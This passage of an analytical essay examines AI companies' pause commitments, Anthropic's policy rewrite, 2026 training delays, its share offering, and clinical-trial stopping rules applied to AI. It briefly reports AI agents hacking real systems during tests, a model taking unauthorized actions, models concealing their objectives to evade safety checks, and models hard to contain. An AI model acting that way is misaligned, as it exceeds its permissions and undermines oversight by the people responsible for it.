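Neither condition covers a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are all within three months of building such a model, and one of the others has poor safeguards. The first condition does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor is careless. Anthropic may then go ahead even if it cannot make a strong argument that its own model is safe.

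This situation is common. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promises therefore apply mainly when a delay would harm Anthropic least, because it is either well ahead or competing only with companies that are also being careful.

Anthropic's third promise about competitors is to try to match any rival's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and costs about the same or less to implement. It does not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

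Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause in version 3.1 of its policy, on April 2, 2026. It said that this had always been true and that it was only clarifying the language. The statement makes clear that the policy is not a promise to continue, but it gives outsiders no way to tell when a pause is due.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other.

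When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause commitment. He also cited the promise to define the next level's conditions by the time the company reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. The conversations were private, so outsiders have only his account, but it is consistent with what Hubinger wrote in public.

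After the rewrite, Hubinger said that he had described the policy's thresholds and had not promised that they would never change. The policy had always allowed revisions, and no model had yet triggered a pause, so in that narrow sense the rewrite was a redefinition.

The critics' broader complaint is that people have little reason to rely on a commitment if the company can withdraw it once it looks burdensome. Anthropic's staff had nevertheless used this one to reassure people. Ruben Bloom, another critic, said he had been told in 2022 to worry less because Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company did, its defenders offered the Responsible Scaling Policy as reassurance instead.

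Most of these critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise merely because it had made one. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thought openly backing away from the policy was much better than quietly changing it just before a release. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time even though doing so significantly hurt the company.

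Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first viewed Anthropic's rewritten policy negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and that a report describing a high risk and then justifying going ahead will attract less attention. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

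Williams and Freund also question whether Anthropic followed its own reasoning far enough. If acting alone puts a developer at too great a disadvantage, they argue, the company should push harder for regulation. They suggest it could also have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. That has not clearly happened. Google DeepMind added a set of earlier thresholds in April, and OpenAI announced in August that it would extend its framework to cover training.

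### Restraint without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. GovAI notes that the policy had listed them as a capability under assessment until the February rewrite removed them.

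On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some that run power, water and healthcare systems, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The company expected that many competitors might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without similar safeguards, so the restriction could give defenders only a temporary advantage. Anthropic presumably lost some sales because of the restriction, but not all, since the organizations in the program could use the model.

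That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after AI agents attacked real computer systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a UK AI Security Institute test.

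These pauses were responses to accidents rather than to a threshold set in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. OpenAI did create one automatic rule. Its new monitoring tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and the activity pauses if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. The rule is narrow, but it doesn't require an executive under commercial pressure to decide when to pause.

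The incidents also prompted more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to sign an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

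Amodei also said that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The forecasters think this is a slight underestimate.

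The likely explanation is that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can continue with smaller experiments during the delay and apply what they learn to the model they start training in January. The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, they estimate that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

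The forecast is uncertain, and it estimates only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training the model, which the delay could achieve even if it barely slowed progress. But the company will decide for itself whether the improvements are enough.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. Without Anthropic's training schedule, outsiders can't tell how much it gave up by delaying. The delay is also too short to be the extended pause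 that would make Mowshowitz concede.

In the same essay, Amodei called for a law that would block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The law would resemble the promise Anthropic removed in February, but it would bind every American developer. The proposal is consistent with the company's argument against stopping alone, and it partly addresses GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was doing too little to seek regulation.

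### Competition, revenue and the share offering

Anthropic has publicly acknowledged pressure from competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Amodei, warned that commercial incentives could drive companies into a "race to the bottom" on safety.

Anthropic's finances help explain why falling behind would hurt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks one cause was that its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. If he is right, customers move quickly when a competitor has a better model.

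Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. That is nearly twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is counting on rapid growth. But it had $131 billion on hand and had brought in more than it spent in the first half of the year, so a six-week delay would not threaten its survival unless customers left as a result.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during much of this period. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. It published the full document on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19 after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic had removed its pause commitment more than three months before the first filing, and no public document connects the removal to the offering.

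Selling shares can increase the pressure to keep growing, but Anthropic's structure limits what new shareholders can demand. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. The founders jointly control 50.1 percent of shareholder votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Investors who want faster releases therefore can't force them by voting. They can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal duty to the public could lead some to value the stock less.

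Anthropic gave investors unusually blunt warnings in its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show that Anthropic is cautious. But they make it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told safety might affect the business.

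Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. Five weeks later the company announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, which slows that kind of automation. These were modest steps, but they went further than he had expected.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. One day's trading cannot show why, and the rise might have been unrelated. Still, it counts against the claim that the stock market makes even a short delay impossible.

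Anthropic accepted a much clearer commercial cost in a dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, the same month it removed its pause commitment, it refused to allow the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

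That commitment concerned how customers may use a model, not a capability threshold, but keeping it shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business on principle. Mowshowitz has more faith in an AI company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later, and the record fits that view. Anthropic could judge what it would lose by refusing the Pentagon when the demand arrived, but when it promised in 2023 to pause, it had to guess what it would lose by pausing years later.

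### What employees and critics feared

By the autumn, some of the developers' staff doubted that their employers would hold back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

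Employees who knew what releasing these models would mean told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. The companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company named a result that would make it stop.

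Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore weak evidence of how many employees share these fears, but better evidence that the disagreement includes people with direct knowledge of the models.

On November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers objected that the company warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its February decision to drop the pause commitment. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

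People with such different views are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done instead, so the statement is mainly evidence of how widely people distrust the company. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days later. Amodei described the delay as proactive. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so the company may have decided to delay it before the statement appeared.

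## What can AI developers take from clinical trials, and what can they not?

AI developers can borrow many of the procedures around a trial's stopping boundary, such as rules on who decides, who sees the results and how soon. They can't borrow the statistics that give the boundary its meaning, and trials offer little guidance on what to do when a competitor keeps going.

### Six points of comparison

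A trial's control group shows what would have happened without the drug. A developer can arrange a similar comparison for a narrow skill, as Anthropic did when it gave only some of its biologists access to a model. The Carnegie Endowment suggests two substitutes for the weapons experiment that nobody can run. Volunteers could do comparable laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, or consult a human expert over a chat program, which would show where advice helps most. But some questions, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, can't be tested against a control group, because there is no second copy of the company working without AI.

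Trials also have a countable outcome, though counting it takes judgment, as the dispute over tolbutamide showed. A developer has only test scores to go on, because the catastrophe it wants to prevent hasn't happened. Those scores can understate what a model can do, or overstate it if the model has memorized similar tasks.

The designer of a trial can calculate how often a boundary would stop a trial of a useless drug. An AI developer could estimate how often its tests give false alarms from older models that have proved harmless, although these are much weaker than the models it needs to test. It can't measure how often its tests miss a danger, because nobody has a set of models confirmed to be catastrophically dangerous. Trials deserve less credit for this than they usually get, since the calculation helps only if somebody has set a boundary, and most trials in the DISCO survey had none.

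A trial's sponsor normally doesn't see the interim results, but a developer's engineers need test results to fix the model. A company can still set the pass marks before the model is finished and keep graders from knowing which participants had AI help. Monitoring in trials isn't fully independent either, because the sponsor usually picks and pays the monitoring committee.

The FDA can order a trial to stop, though it did not act on a report of severe reactions in the OTC gene therapy trial. In the summer of 2026, US officials similarly used export controls to halt finished AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks as a result. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. According to Fortune, the administration acted "with few rules or transparency", so these halts had little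 in common with stopping at a threshold agreed in advance.

The biggest difference is that competitors can undo the benefit of an AI developer's pause. Once Pfizer stopped giving patients torcetrapib, they were safe from the drug whatever other companies did. An AI developer that pauses protects the public only from its own next model, and a less careful rival may soon release a similar one.

### Ten tests and a false alarm

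An invented example shows why the unknown error rate matters. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for different dangers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of flagging a harmless model. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

To bring this down to 5 percent, the developer has to raise the line on each test until a harmless model crosses it only about 0.5 percent of the time, which makes real dangers easier to miss. If scores vary by chance along a normal curve, the original line is 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the new one is 2.57. A dangerous model that scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above a harmless one on the relevant test would have an average score above the original line but below the new one.

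| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm on at least one of ten tests | Real danger missed on the relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the original line | 40% | 20% |
| Score above the raised line | 5% | 53% |
| Score above the original line twice, the second time on fresh tasks | 2.5% | 35% |

Raising the threshold makes the developer more likely to miss the danger than to catch it. Repeating the test leads to fewer false alarms and fewer missed dangers than raising the threshold, because the second test adds information. But the developer still misses more dangers than if it had acted on the first result, since it only repeats tests with alarming results. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. A developer could reduce the problem by also repeating tests that the model narrowly passed.

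How much evidence a developer should require before acting depends on how disruptive the response would be. A developer can act on a single alarm if the response is another test or a temporary safeguard, much as trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. It may reasonably ask for more evidence before halting training.

Tests of one model often overlap, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be below 40 percent. The 5 percent figure is an assumption that no developer can currently check for its most important tests.

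### Procedures worth borrowing

Six features of trials could help with problems that have already arisen at AI companies.

| Procedure | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Existing AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter naming who decides | Disputes over who may interpret the rule | Less room to improvise | Anthropic and OpenAI name their chief executives as decision-makers |
| Independent committee with direct access to results | Executives judge the tests that could delay their own product | Risk of leaks; few qualified people | METR staff working inside Anthropic, who can only advise |
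| Safety margin below the threshold | Tests that come late or understate a model's ability | Safeguards on models that may not need them | Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels |
| Deadline for deciding | Crossings that nobody declares | Decisions on thin evidence | OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving safety alerts |
| Published reasons for each override | Outsiders can't judge the decision | Exposure of secrets; lawsuits | Anthropic's risk reports |
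| Outside power to halt | A developer can ignore everyone else | Slow, mistaken or political decisions | EU powers over sales; US export controls |

A charter is the easiest of these to adopt, and a company can do so without waiting for its rivals. It should cover disputes as well as routine approvals. Anthropic, for example, could let its trust decide whether marginal risk has played "a major role" in a decision, a question its policy leaves open. It could also follow the FDA's draft advice on removing committee members by stating when it may end an outside evaluator's access and who must approve this.

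An independent committee would help more, but it is harder to set up. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff, and wants them to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. To come closer to a trial committee, the evaluators would need to run some tests themselves, see the raw results as soon as executives do, and know they were testing the right model. Alaga and Schuett note in *Coordinated pausing* that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one OpenAI released. One remedy they suggest is comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Each outsider with this much access also increases the risk of a leak or theft.

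Borderline cases still arise with a safety margin. If Anthropic had set a warning line at 1.5 times the normal pace of progress, its staff could have argued over 1.47 instead of 1.97, but a mistake at 1.47 leaves time to correct it. Alaga and Schuett add that the standard for resuming work could be stricter than the standard for pausing. Otherwise a developer could make a small change to a model, retest it until it scored just below the line, and resume work.

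A deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a default outcome. For example, a developer could promise to treat the model as having crossed unless someone shows within 30 days that it is below the threshold. Without a default, staff who want to avoid an unwelcome answer can keep asking for more tests. OpenAI's rule for safety alerts already has such a default. But a strict default could give a company a new reason to set its thresholds high.

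Published reasons are most convincing if the developer writes some of them before testing. The tamoxifen committee voted on hypothetical results, and a developer could do the same with little effort. It might state what it would do if a model passed most automated tests for a dangerous ability but most of the developer's staff doubted that the model had that ability. Anthropic faced almost exactly this situation with Opus 4.6. Publishing answers to hypothetical cases would also reveal fewer secrets than publishing the real evidence, much of which Anthropic removed from METR's November review.

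An outside power to halt is the only item on the list that works against an unwilling company. Anthropic asked Congress to create such a power in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), its proposal would let the government block or delay the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

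An official applying those figures would still have to forecast the damage from ambiguous tests, even though the figures look as precise as a trial's boundary. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes an OpenAI proposal for specifying the limits on state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. Lifland accepts that officials would make contested judgments, but would still rather give them the power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

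### When a lone pause fails

Even a developer with all these procedures has to consider what its competitors will do. The payoffs below are hypothetical. If there is no catastrophe, a developer gets 100 points for finishing ahead of its rival, 70 for a tie and 40 for finishing behind. If there is a catastrophe, both get zero. The probability of catastrophe is 50 percent if either developer continues and 10 percent if both pause. In that second case they tie, so each expects 0.9 × 70 = 63 points.

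| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 63 for each | 20 for the developer, 50 for the rival |
| Developer continues | 50 for the developer, 20 for the rival | 35 for each |

A developer that pauses while its rival continues gets 20 points instead of 35 and does not reduce the danger. If the rival also pauses, the developer gets 63 points instead of the 50 it would get by continuing. Developers can therefore keep a promise to pause only if the rival does, without any penalty for breaking it, provided each can see what the other is doing.

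Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a different model to the labs, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by continuing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI need not be like that, because a developer that races ahead alone may also destroy itself. He compares AI development to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best if they all cooperate, but each has reason to cooperate only if he expects the others to. The 50 and 10 percent used here come from his example, which concerns two countries.

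The developers' beliefs about the danger determine which model applies. If they think the chance of catastrophe is only 20 percent if anyone continues, continuing alone is worth 80 points and a joint pause is worth 63. Each developer would then break the promise to pause unless the penalty for breaking it exceeded 17 points. With these payoffs, a voluntary pause holds only if both developers put the danger of continuing above 37 percent. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who doesn't believe in the risk at all will race regardless.

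Whether a developer should pause also depends on how much it trusts its rivals. With the original figures, a developer that can't see whether its rival has paused should pause only if it is at least 54 percent sure that the rival has. That is a modest requirement with one rival, but it is harder to meet with several. If each of six rivals is 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all six do is only 53 percent.

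### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett worked out a scheme for such a joint pause in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
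4. The developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard.

The scheme would also restrict access to similar models already on the market. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The proposal does not specify what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, so it has the same measurement problem as the companies' own frameworks.

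Developers could coordinate a pause in four ways. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, give a shared auditor the power to trigger a pause, or obey a law requiring one. Alaga and Schuett favor the shared auditor as the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and want a legal requirement eventually. The auditor would also decide when work could resume, which would give it more authority than a clinical trial's monitoring committee has.

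A joint pause creates temptations that a trial doesn't. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome an alarm as a chance to catch up, while a leader might raise one to hold back its rivals. Companies could also keep improving their methods on small models during the pause and advance suddenly when it ended. Alaga and Schuett admit that their case for the benefits rests on plausibility because nobody had tried the scheme.

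### The antitrust difficulty

An agreement between competitors to stop making a product is a classic violation of antitrust law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts usually hold agreements to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for them, and they could treat a joint pause by AI developers the same way.

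Safety may not be an adequate defense even if a court does weigh the reasons. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that relied on this defense would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

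Firm commitments, notification, inspections and penalties make a joint pause reliable, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are evidence of an agreement. A voluntary pause by one company avoids this danger, but it is also the pause that fails in the payoff table. Contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

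The issue arose in practice in 2026. Felstead reports that Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, Amodei asked for permission to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Within a week, subscribers to AI services had sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

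Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking to slow down together are the current leaders, and a slowdown combined with expensive rules could protect them from newcomers. The administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Companies may not need a full antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed one but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

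### A legal waiting period

Amodei proposed such a law in November 2026, based on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. Under the speed limit, the most distinctive of the five, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, as Lifland quotes the proposal, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially.

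The waiting period avoids two of the problems that weakened earlier promises. It begins whether or not the tests show a danger, so a company can't postpone it by calling the results ambiguous. It would also apply to every American developer, so none would fall behind another by complying. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the period.

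But unless the agency stepped in, a company could start using a model after 90 days even if nobody had settled whether it was safe. Under an FDA clinical hold, by contrast, the trial stays stopped until the agency is satisfied. Someone would also have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company might avoid the rule by making many small upgrades. Embedded evaluators could check whether staff were using a model too early, but only if they could see the company's everyday research.

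Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so the real effect could be smaller. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait and a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research. An inspector could probably measure computing power more easily than danger.

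The two men also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. If he is right, a domestic waiting period would help but would not be enough.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The second point matters because a company could otherwise defend itself in court by showing that it had met the letter of a weak threshold.

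### The case for flexible rules

Rigid rules would have produced some bad decisions in both fields. A committee required to follow a p-value rule would have stopped the AML12 leukemia trial because of a benefit that later disappeared. In AI, rapid progress has already made some fixed tests and thresholds obsolete. If a company had to pause whenever one of ten tests raised an alarm, it would often pause unnecessarily, and people might take its next warning less seriously.

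Laws are also slow to change. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend or withdraw guidance more easily if the technology makes it outdated. Alaga and Schuett, who want binding rules, concede that voluntary pausing can adapt faster when models turn out to be more or less dangerous than expected. They also expect whoever decides when work may resume to need discretion.

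These are good reasons for letting someone exercise judgment, but that person doesn't have to be the developer's chief executive. Tightening rules is also less risky than loosening them, so a developer could remain free to tighten its rules at any time but need an independent committee's consent to loosen them once testing had begun. Anthropic would then have needed consent to change the cutoff in its virus trial, and might well have received it, since it had consulted experts about the change.
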